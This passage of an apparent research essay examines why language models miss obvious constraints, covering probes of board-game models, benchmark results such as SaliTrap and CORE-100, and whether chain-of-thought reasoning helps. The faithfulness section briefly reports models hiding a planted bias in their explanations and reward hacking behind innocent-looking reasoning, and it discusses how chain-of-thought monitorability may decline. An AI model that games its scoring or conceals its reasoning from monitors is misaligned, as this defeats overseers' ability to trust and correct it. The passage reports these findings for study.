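Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested for illegal moves more systematically. They trained 24 chess models and had each play Black against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 made illegal moves. One model, trained on next-token prediction with 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this program. It did so in 17% of games when White played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability.

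A second program picked moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. Against the same model, it succeeded 54% of the time, less often than a program that moved at random (67%). If the model had relied on the board the probe read, these moves should have caused more illegal moves than random ones did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board found by the probe has no causal role in the prediction. This seems to contradict Karvonen, but Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer of the network, and in Karvonen's models the board was clearest somewhat earlier. Their probes may have read a leftover copy of the board while the model used another.

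Chatbots are in a worse position than any of these models when they write about the end of the world. The game models were trained on millions of complete games with the same few rules. But Marcello points out that a chatbot has few examples of worlds that have really ended, and that even stories in which the world ends don't go on for pages about nobody being there.

### What a probe can show

A probe's score means little until one knows what score was possible without the ability in question. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is how well simple features of the input already predict the answer, and the ceiling is how well the complete input could predict it. The useful number is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

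U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a small network had to combine the results of several studies. When the data became noisier, the probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 0.78 of the distance from floor to ceiling before the change and 0.82 after, so the network handled the noisier data as well as it had handled the original data. By a similar calculation, Karvonen's chess probe covers 98% of the distance if the random network's 74.7% is the floor and 100% is the ceiling.

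Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model uses the information. A probe is a separate program that researchers attach to the network, and it may detect information that the network's later steps don't use. Suppose the activations form a list of numbers h, the probe computes a weighted sum w·h to predict whether the car is needed, and the model computes another weighted sum u·h to choose between "drive" and "walk". If w and u are at right angles, a change in h can reverse the probe's answer without changing the model's choice. The same thing can happen in real networks, which have many more steps.

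Researchers usually check this by editing the model's activations, as in the board-game studies. A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the probe may have found only part of a representation that is spread over many directions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that this objection hardly matters, because a model that has accurate, easily readable information but acts on a worse version of it is still failing to turn what it has into good decisions. That is a reasonable definition of the failure, but it leaves open whether to start by fixing the representation or the step that reads it.

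Such edits have worked less well in language models than in Othello. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that information about the state of the task could be recovered from the models' activations but didn't always guide their actions. Changing the text of a model's reasoning, sometimes by inserting a single suggested action, strongly shifted its choice, but editing an internal representation that predicted how settled the choice was did not reliably shift it. The stories about Mary and her cheeseburger loosely fit this pattern, since the activations reflected an oddity that hardly affected most models' ratings.

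In a more alarming example from medicine, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on case descriptions written by physicians, some of them hazardous. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a probe of the model would score the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's own answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The study reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. The first measures ranking, and a model can rank cases perfectly and still miss half the hazards if its threshold for flagging them is too high.

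*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that a poorly placed cut-off can hide a model's ability to tell valid items from invalid ones. A small model asked to judge whether items were valid answered yes every time. Half of them were valid, so it scored 50%. Yet the margin by which it preferred "yes" was usually larger for the valid items, with a ranking score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. Moving the cut-off on this margin from zero to a better value raised accuracy to 81%, without a probe or any retraining.

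The distance sweeps for the car wash look rather similar. The purpose of the errand had an effect, but in most models a strong initial bias towards walking outweighed it.

Jiao and colleagues studied Maia-2, a network that takes a chess position and a player's rating and predicts the move a person with that rating would make, including mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which it predicts a blunder at the lowest ratings and the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% and barely changed with the rating. Maia-2 seems to represent a threat just as well when it predicts a beginner's move that overlooks it.

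They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move. On positions left out of the retraining, Maia-2's accuracy for players rated below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain may be new learning, since the researchers trained a separate last layer for each concept and showed it the right moves. But amplifying features related to the concept, without retraining, also raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. Maia-2 isn't a language model, and its developers built it to copy human errors. Still, it shows that a network can have what it needs for the right answer and reliably give the wrong one, which was only a possibility in the example with w and u.

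### Keeping track of boxes, and the circuits that do it

To follow a story, a model has to attach each fact to the right person or thing, which researchers call *binding*. In a simple test of this, the model reads what several boxes contain, such as an apple in Box F and a computer in Box Q, and then has to name what is in Box F. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov ran this test in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* on five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Qwen got 99% right, Gemma 2 91%, Llama 3 80%, Mistral 77% and OLMo 42%. The same models scored between 92% and 100% on the study's three tests of syntax.

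OLMo writes grammatical English but often fails to identify the object in a box, such as an apple. This is at least close to a plain case of the first hypothesis, because the question is as direct as it could be. But the example is also easy because nothing moves, so a model can answer by finding the earlier mention of Box F and copying the object next to it. A story in which a character dies, or a car stays at home, requires the model to update what it has recorded.

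Models can also answer correctly when asked about a connection but leave it out of a decision. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) asked eight models which identity a cultural association belonged to, and separately gave them choices in which the association was relevant. The models expressed the association much more strongly when asked directly, by 0.22 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people sometimes would rather a model didn't act on a cultural association.

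Hanna and colleagues were mainly interested in whether models handle grammar and situations with different parts of the network, as the human brain seems to. They compared five formal tasks, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", with functional ones, including the boxes. For each task they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections that is enough to do the task. To test a candidate, they ran the model on a normal input but replaced the activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting input, such as "the key". They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

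F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the score of the whole model, m_C the score with only the circuit intact, and m_0 the score with everything replaced. The researchers kept the smallest circuit they could find with F of at least 0.85. On average, these circuits contained 0.7% of the model's connections for subject-verb agreement and 3% for a task about the colours of objects on a table.

The answer depended on how Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits. One method divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. The median was 0.15 for two formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal and a functional task. This is hardly a difference, so they found no single region for grammar like the language network in the brain. The other method runs the circuit for one task on a different task and calculates F again. The median was 0.11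 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a formal task and a functional one, and the formal tasks formed a group of their own. These values are all low, so a circuit for one task is mostly useless for another task of either kind.

The tasks about boxes, coloured objects and who gives what to whom shared more of their circuits than most tasks did, with an average overlap of 0.27. The models may reuse some machinery for keeping track of things. The study covers only small models and one-word answers, and it doesn't examine mistakes. Partly separate circuits could explain how a model gets the grammar right and the situation wrong, but they don't show whether the circuit for the situation failed or something else overrode it.

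### Asking again without the task

Outsiders can't probe the internals of the commercial chatbots that gave the original car-wash advice, but anybody can question them twice. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* does this with a benchmark called SaliTrap. It has 1,145 requests that can't be carried out but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In one, a landscaper whose only container is a funnel with an open outlet has to move 300 kilograms of sand 120 metres, 8 kilograms at a time, and wants to know the number of trips, the cost and the best schedule.

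The funnel is a missing prerequisite, one of four types of trap. Environmental mismatches put a tool where it can't work, such as a compass in a powerful magnetic field. A third type of request assumes that the body can do something impossible or breaks the order of time, such as studying the day after tomorrow to improve an exam result from the day before yesterday. Rule mismatches offer a substitute that no institution would accept, such as arcade tokens at a supermarket checkout.

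To pass, a model has to point out the problem early and decline to do the calculation. If it sees the problem but does the calculation anyway, the benchmark counts this as *sycophantic compliance*. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, and eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows how often a model complied when it had noticed the problem early.

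| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed but complied | Complied, if it noticed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 23% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

The study gives a higher figure for GLM-5.1, saying the model complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap. But that percentage is calculated only from cases in which the model failed, so it excludes every case in which it recognised the trap and refused. With the refusals included, the figure is about 56%, or 62% if cases in which the model noticed the problem late are excluded, as they are in the table. Either figure is still remarkably high for a model that has just observed that the plan can't work.

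These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark's items were selected for making models fail. A program tried each draft on one of four strong models. If the model spotted the trap too easily, another program rewrote the request to hide the trap better. The final selection favoured the drafts that caused the worst failures and kept up to five versions of each scenario. The four models used for this, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were also among the 12 tested, so the ranking may place them too low. SaliTrap also has no feasible requests for comparison, so a model that called every request impossible would score very well.

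The definition of failure is also strict. A reply that warned the landscaper about the funnel and then worked out the cost in case a bucket turned up might count as sycophantic compliance. Yet a user could find that reply helpful, and it is fairly clear evidence that the model knows the fact it is supposed to lack, since the reply states it.

The researchers took every case of sycophantic compliance from four models and asked again in three ways. In the first, they added a note to the original request that its premise might be impossible. In the second, they told the model that the request was a trap and asked the model to explain it. In the third, they dropped the request and gave only a one-sentence statement of the central problem, asking whether it was realistic and why. The table shows how often each model gave a passing answer.

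| Model | Hint that the premise may be impossible | Told that it is a trap | Question without the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

The study concludes that models have the necessary common sense and that the task suppresses it. This is almost certainly right for the cases it re-examined, but in those cases the models had already noticed the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 55.5% of all items, but only 13.2% of all items were sycophantic compliance, so the re-questioning covers about a quarter of its failures. It leaves out those in which the model did the whole calculation without mentioning the funnel, where missing knowledge would be most likely.

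The question without the task may also have been too easy. The benchmark describes the sentence it used as a statement of the impossibility, so the wording might have revealed much of the answer. No realistic statements were included to catch a model that always answers no, though a passing answer did need a sound explanation, which a model couldn't supply by guessing. For the silent failures, a general instruction to check the premise first made most of them disappear in the two models tested. Such an instruction seems unlikely to teach a model that sand runs out of a funnel, so this is some indirect evidence that the models already knew such facts.

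### Which errors does each explanation fit?

Unused knowledge is a better explanation than missing knowledge for the car wash error and many of the errors in SaliTrap. Any current chatbot can state the facts involved, and the models' preferences shift when those facts apply, but not far enough. Unused knowledge also makes sense of the reply from Claude Opus 4.5, which proposed walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. The reply included the car but overlooked that walking would leave it at home.

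Missing or faulty representations better explain other errors, such as OLMo's trouble with the boxes and the Othello model's collapse after a detour. In both cases the model had to keep a record of a particular situation, and general knowledge could not have made up for a bad record. Many contradictions in long stories may have the same cause, including the renaming of the bishop, whose new name went into the model's notes.

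ChatGPT could say what was wrong with Harold's ending once someone told it where to look, so it had the general fact. But its activations may not have marked the world as empty while it was writing about Harold's admirers. It may have worked that out only when asked. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe the 2022 version of ChatGPT to find out, and the results from games suggest that both answers are possible. A model can maintain an accurate board and use it, maintain one without using it, or rely on familiar sequences, which works until an unfamiliar position comes up.

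## Does step-by-step reasoning fix the problem?

Writing out some reasoning before the answer might help a model use a fact that it has and needs but would otherwise leave unused. This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits the idea to Reynolds and McDonell in 2021 and to two papers from 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples with intermediate steps in the prompt. Large models then wrote similar steps for new problems and solved more of them. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" often helped even without examples.

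Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked for them. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o1-preview or DeepSeek R1, is further trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. When an ordinary chatbot reasons on request, its steps are part of the reply, and post-training has pushed its replies towards looking helpful and harmless. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward the final answer, so the steps can be long and full of false starts if they tend to lead to the right answer.

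### Why writing out steps can help

One account is that step-by-step reasoning helps by allowing more computation. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A 60-layer model that must answer immediately has only 60 sequential steps between the end of the question and the first word of the answer. If it writes 200 tokens first, each one goes back in at the bottom of the stack, and the longest possible sequence grows to 60 × 201, or about 12,000 steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes current reasoning models as relying heavily on their chains of thought for this kind of serial computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), put a limit on how much serial computation a transformer can do without writing anything down.

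A second explanation is that the model can reread its intermediate results. To multiply 17 by 24, it might first work out that 17 × 20 is 340. If that result doesn't appear until layer 50, the first 50 layers can't use it when they process later tokens, because information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. Once the model has written "340", the number is part of the input and every layer can use it.

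The third account is about which text is likely to follow. A model's answer depends on everything before it, including its own reasoning, so the overall probability of answering "drive" is an average over the chains of thought it might write:

P(drive) = Σ P(r) × P(drive | r)

Here P(r) is the probability of writing the reasoning r, and P(drive | r) is the probability of answering "drive" after it. A text that has just mentioned getting the car to the car wash will probably continue with somebody driving it there. By this account, a good prompt makes the model more likely to write down the relevant fact, which it already knows, and the answer follows from that.

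The car-wash question needs hardly any computation and has no intermediate results to track, so the first two accounts explain more about arithmetic than about this error. The error depends mainly on what the reasoning mentions.

### The same question, worked twice

The table shows two invented chains of thought about a car wash 50 metres away. One starts with the user's goal and the other with the distance.

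| Step | Starting from the goal | Starting from the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants a clean car. | The car wash is 50 metres away. |
| 2 | A car wash can only clean a car that is there. | At 5 km/h, walking takes 36 seconds. |
| 3 | The car is probably at home. | Starting the car, pulling out and parking take about two minutes. |
| 4 | So the car has to travel the 50 metres. | Driving also uses fuel. |
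| 5 | Walking would leave the car behind. | Walking is quicker and cheaper. |
| Answer | Drive | Walk |

The steps on the right correctly compare two ways for a person to cover 50 metres. More steps of the same kind, about parking or exercise, would only strengthen the case for walking.

The method on the left also works if the user only wants to buy a gift card. That goal requires a person at the counter, so the answer becomes "walk".

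Real answers often resemble the right-hand column. Jo classified the wrong answers from one set of experiments and found that about 70% treated the question as a matter of distance. Another 20% or so added reasons such as saving fuel. The remaining 10% said that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these suggested driving the car through the wash bay on arrival.

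### Stating the task first

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash, it had answered "drive", while every chatbot Jo tried answered "walk". Jo wanted to know which part of InterviewMate's prompt was responsible. One candidate was STAR, a format for interview answers that covers the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Another was a user profile stating that Sarah was at home and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, 20 times with each of six prompts.

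| Prompt | Correct answers out of 20 | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 4.6 seconds |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 | 7.6 seconds |
| Role and profile | 6 | 8.8 seconds |
| Role and STAR | 17 | 7.9 seconds |
| Role, STAR and profile | 19 | 9.1 seconds |
| All of these, plus background notes | 20 | 8.3 seconds |

STAR clearly did better than the profile, with 17 correct answers against 6, even though the profile gave the car's location and STAR added no facts. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). Jo also credits the profile with a further 10 percentage points on top of STAR, and the background notes with another 5, but these gains are two answers and one answer. The same test applied to 17 and 20 correct answers gives p = 0.23, so the data don't show that either addition helped beyond STAR.

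With the role alone, the model took almost as long to respond as with STAR, so it probably wrote about as much, and it was still wrong every time. Extra text was evidently not enough. But this isn't a clean test of the computation account, because the model may have given its recommendation first and then used the rest of the response to justify it.

In the Task step of all 17 correct answers, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described a task that was mainly about the person. With these figures, the formula gives P(drive) = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

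That is what the third account predicts, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the answer. A model that was already likely to recommend walking might be more likely to describe the task as getting somebody to the car wash. To test whether the wording affects the answer, someone would have to write the Task line for the model, sometimes about the car and sometimes about the person, and see whether the answer changed.

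### The same steps in a longer prompt

A few weeks later, InterviewMate itself began to answer "walk". Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, traced this to a system prompt that had grown to more than 60 lines. The prompt still included STAR, but it also had rules about style, length and the use of exact figures. Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the original ten-line prompt and with two versions of the long one, each containing a different job candidate's profile.

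The short prompt produced 20 correct answers out of 20, then 100 out of 100 in a repeat. The long prompt produced 0 out of 20 with one profile and 6 out of 20 with the other.

Jo concludes that newer models get more out of STAR, since Sonnet 4.5 had scored 85% with the same ten lines. Jo may be right, but the second study never gave Sonnet 4.6 the question alone. The newer model might have answered correctly without any help, so its perfect score is weak evidence of STAR's effect. The failures with the long prompt do show that including the STAR instructions somewhere in the prompt doesn't guarantee the right answer.

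Jo attributes the result to the order of the reply. The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", which may have led it to state a conclusion before reasoning. In a separate trial with a related prompt, the reply began "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be driven there because it was being washed, and ended by advising the user to drive. Reasoning that comes after an answer can contradict it but can't improve it. Jo also cites experiments by Tam and colleagues (2024) in which strict output formats reduced reasoning performance by 10% to 30%. This can happen, for example, when the format puts the answer field before the reasoning field.

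The example is probably not typical. Jo also counted how many replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, whatever they recommended. With the first profile, none of the 20 did. Most would have mentioned it if the model had merely answered too soon and then reasoned well. The rest of the prompt suggests other causes. It limited most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps, and it had the model play a candidate at a job interview. Jo changed all of this at once, so the study can't show which instruction caused the failures. Deleting one line at a time would be a simple way to find out.

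With the second profile, Jo's automatic word patterns found seven replies that mentioned the car was needed, but only two of these were among the six correct ones. In the other four correct replies, the patterns found no sign that the model had identified the problem.

### Prompts on paired questions

Both of Jo's studies use only the car-wash question, so a prompt that simply favoured driving would have looked like an improvement. Li and colleagues tested prompts on the paired questions of CORE-100, where a prompt counts as an improvement only if it raises selectivity.

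One of three instructions was added before each question: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for achieving the goal, or to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. The last two are close to the left-hand column of the worked example. The table shows the change in selectivity for each model.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
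|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |

Six of the 12 changes were for the worse. Li and colleagues had *preregistered* these comparisons (fixed the analysis in advance) and corrected for the number of tests. Without a correction, 12 independent tests of useless prompts would produce at least one "significant" result 46% of the time at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95¹²). The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. Only DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0032 × 12 = 0.038. The gain was four points in selectivity, and the model was already near the top.

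Instructing GPT-5.4 to list conditions made it worse. It applied absent constraints 4.9 percentage points more often, while its accuracy on questions with a real constraint rose by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model being near its ceiling, but that doesn't quite explain it, because GPT-5.4 still had room to improve by 8.4 points. Nearly all of its misses were in the 16 scenarios where an object has to be present. Listing conditions should help with these scenarios, yet the instruction corrected only about a twentieth of the misses.

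The format of the test may be part of the reason. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, and the added instructions didn't change that. A reasoning model can work through the steps before it replies, but any other model has to choose first and list the conditions afterwards, much as in Jo's example. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction that helped DeepSeek R1 seemed to harm GPT-OSS-120B, which is also a reasoning model.

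Li and colleagues' earlier benchmark, HOB, let models answer freely, and the instruction to list conditions seemed to work much better there. The share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. It improved both on prompts with the constraint (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and on those without it (from 58.9% to 70.9%), which greater caution alone wouldn't produce. Llama 4 Scout's total also rose, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the instruction made it worse on prompts with the constraint, the ones it was meant to help with, where its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

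HOB and CORE-100 use different pairs, answer formats and grading, and Li and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so listing conditions may still help when the list comes before the answer.

### Large gains on impossible tasks

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* reports much larger improvements on SaliTrap, its benchmark of impossible requests. The study tested three instructions on two models. The first told the model to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. The second told it to follow fixed steps, starting with a one-sentence verdict on whether the task was feasible. The third warned it that the question might contain an impossible premise. The study counts an answer as a hard failure if it goes ahead with the task without objecting.

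| Instruction | GLM-5.1: avoided the trap | GLM-5.1: hard failures | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: avoided the trap | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: hard failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the requirements | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Fixed steps | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

The fixed steps helped least with avoiding the trap, though they almost eliminated hard failures. More than half of the answers under this instruction neither avoided the trap nor counted as hard failures. In most of those, the model presumably mentioned the problem and then did the calculation despite being told to stop. The study suggests that a rigid format can lead the model to note the missing condition as a formality, without any effect on the rest of its answer.

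SaliTrap has no feasible requests, so the study didn't measure whether the instructions also caused false alarms, where a model rejects a feasible request. For GLM-5.1, the instruction to check the requirements raised trap avoidance by 31.5 percentage points. The gain in selectivity would be 31.5 points minus any rise in false alarms. Most of the gain would remain if false alarms rose by 5 points, but almost none would if they rose by 31.

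Li and colleagues also tried a fourth instruction, which they left out of the main comparison because it reveals what the test is about. The model had to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and consider whether its answer would still achieve the goal. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 applied constraints that weren't there 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on questions with a real constraint barely changed, so a test like SaliTrap would have detected no harm.

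SaliTrap's gains may therefore look more impressive than they are because it can't detect false alarms, but that doesn't explain the entire disagreement. Even on the questions where the constraint applied, the three main instructions changed accuracy on CORE-100 by no more than about five points in either direction. The models tested on CORE-100 started out getting at least 87% of those questions right, whereas the two tested on SaliTrap started out avoiding only 26% and 13% of the traps, which had been selected because they caused failures. A hint that something may be impossible is also closer to the solution in SaliTrap, because every scenario there contains something impossible.

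### When the numbers take over

Step-by-step reasoning can also focus first on the prices, routes or quantities and identify the impossibility only later. SaliTrap labels this *CoT Hijacked*, where CoT stands for chain of thought. In the landscaper's request to move sand with a funnel, such a model might calculate that 300 kilograms at 8 kilograms per load takes 38 trips, price them at 8 yuan each, and only then point out that sand runs out of a funnel.

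The published rates imply that between 7% (GLM-5.1) and 17% (DeepSeek-R1) of answers were of this kind. The hard failures seem to include these answers, because the rates for avoided traps, noticed-but-complied answers and hard failures add up to almost 100%.

Requests with more numbers in them had higher rates of hijacking and lower rates of avoidance, and this held within each of the four types of trap. To describe the pattern, the study uses a simple model in which each number weakens the evidence that something is wrong:

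odds of noticing = exp(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − … − λₘ)

Here μ is the strength of the evidence without any numbers, and each λ is the pull of one of the m numbers. If μ is 0, the model notices the problem half the time. Six numbers, the benchmark's average, would reduce that to 14% if each had a pull of 0.3, which is an invented value. The formula is a description, not a discovery about the network, since it assumes that numbers never help. The requests also differed in other ways, so adding numbers one at a time to the same request would be a better test.

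The hijacking label is debatable. The grader read any visible chain of thought along with the reply and looked for signs of awareness in the first 30% of the text. DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning, while several of the commercial models hide theirs. If DeepSeek-R1 began with the number of trips, noticed the funnel halfway through its reasoning and then correctly refused, the grader could still have counted that as hijacking. But finding a problem late and changing course is one of the main benefits reasoning is supposed to have. DeepSeek-R1's high hijacking rate may partly reflect how much of its reasoning the grader could see.

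### Does written reasoning reflect how the model got its answer?

The model Sonar gave the same argument about calories whether it recommended driving or walking to the car wash, so the argument probably didn't determine its recommendation. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

Several studies that Jo summarises found unfaithful reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added features to their prompts that biased models towards a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The models wrote plausible explanations that never mentioned the bias. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would give the same answer if they had to stop reasoning early. On knowledge-heavy tasks they often did, so the remaining steps had made no difference. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025)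 used ordinary prompts without planted bias and found after-the-fact justification in 7% to 13% of cases across several commercial models.

Mathematics allows a stricter check, because each step is either valid or not. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* checked the steps in solutions to grade-school problems and found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the steps before it were sound. Nobody was monitoring the models or rewarding tidy steps, so there was no incentive to disguise the reasoning. An invalid step doesn't prove that the model ignored its written reasoning, since it may have made a mistake and recovered.

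Written reasoning can still influence an answer without fully describing where the answer came from. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, changing a model's written reasoning strongly shifted its choice. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to hide what they are doing on tasks they can't solve without a chain of thought. Models can solve the car-wash question without one, so their written reasoning there is more likely to have no effect on the answer.

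Faithfulness also depends on training. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised bad reasoning during reinforcement learning, and the models kept exploiting flaws in their scoring while writing innocent-looking steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead trained models to include as much information as possible about their output in the chain of thought, which made their behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks.

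Models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that this ability improves as a model's *perplexity* after pretraining falls. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Since developers usually lower perplexity by using more computation and data, a correlation can't show which of these is responsible.

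Some architectural changes also help. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. If the first account of why steps help is right, looping should provide some of the benefit of a chain of thought without the text.

A better-pretrained model may notice a hidden constraint, such as the need to bring the car, without having to write it down, though neither source tested this. But if it misses the constraint, its written steps may offer fewer clues about why. Wang, Low and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, but acknowledge that their own measures are imperfect.

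### When steps help, do nothing or do harm

CORE-100 also includes a version of each question that states the prerequisite, for instance that the couch is far too heavy to carry, but not the answer. This version indicates how much a good reasoning step could help. With the added clause, all ten models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. Llama 4 Scout rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the couch's light gray cover, had almost no effect.

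So step-by-step reasoning should help when the model has overlooked a condition and the steps state that condition, not just a related fact, before the answer. Sarah's profile included the car's location, her driveway, but the model still had to infer that the car needed to move, and it usually didn't.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help when the model has already noticed the condition, when the steps come after the answer, or when they only elaborate on the salient cue. That covers many of the cases above, including perhaps most of the CORE-100 results. Training a model to reason also doesn't ensure that it reasons about the right thing. On CORE-100, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest selectivity, but GPT-OSS-120B, also a reasoning model, had the third-lowest. Li and colleagues left each model on its default settings, and no one has yet tested the same paired questions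 with different amounts of reasoning.

The clearest harm is excessive caution, as when DeepSeek R1 had to imagine that resources were missing. A well-organised argument for the wrong answer may also be harder to correct. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then changed its answer at least 95% of the time without STAR, in two of three cases with STAR, and not in the single case with both STAR and the profile. Those four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Jo's follow-up question comes close to stating the answer.

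## Can the requested style or role explain the error?

Readers don't expect a fairy tale to explain how the wolf learned to talk, or a eulogy to mention the dead man's debts, because they know what kind of text they are reading. A language model has learned from many kinds of text, so when a user asks for a fable, it may write what fables usually contain, even if it would answer a direct question about the same facts differently. If this hypothesis is right, a model could correctly answer that the dead remember nothing and still give Harold his admirers, because fallen heroes in fables have admirers.

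### Chatbots as role-players

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the general idea for chatbots. To turn a model that has only been pretrained into a chatbot, a developer starts the conversation with hidden text that introduces an assistant and gives some sample dialogue, laid out like a play. The model continues this script, and the most plausible continuation of a user's question is what such an assistant would say. Companies then train the model further to make the character friendly, helpful and polite.

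Playing a knowledgeable assistant usually leads a model to give true answers, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but it can also lead to a confident mistake. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. A knowledgeable person would know the right answer or admit to being unsure, but the model answers as such a person would have in 2018.

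"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser more than to an actor who has studied a part. In a game of twenty questions, the model doesn't pick an object at the start. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so a user who regenerates the final reply may get a different object that also fits.

Harold's story contradicts itself, which role-play alone does not predict, because a good improviser's later lines agree with the earlier ones. Role-play leads to a contradiction only if the writers the model imitates would contradict themselves at that point, or if the imitation is imperfect. The role-play explanation is also hard to test, because one can nearly always think of a character who would have given the model's answer. It becomes testable when it predicts how the output will change if the role changes and the facts stay the same.

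### What a fable calls for

Marcello's prompt asked for a story about the goose and didn't mention fables. ChatGPT evidently wrote one anyway, since it began with "Once upon a time" and ended with something like a moral. In *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World*, Marcello attributes the last line to a cliché about fallen heroes. This explains the form of the error quite well, because the mistaken sentence would suit a great many other stories. A model that had simply lost track of the plot could have made a different kind of mistake, such as having Harold lay an egg after his death.

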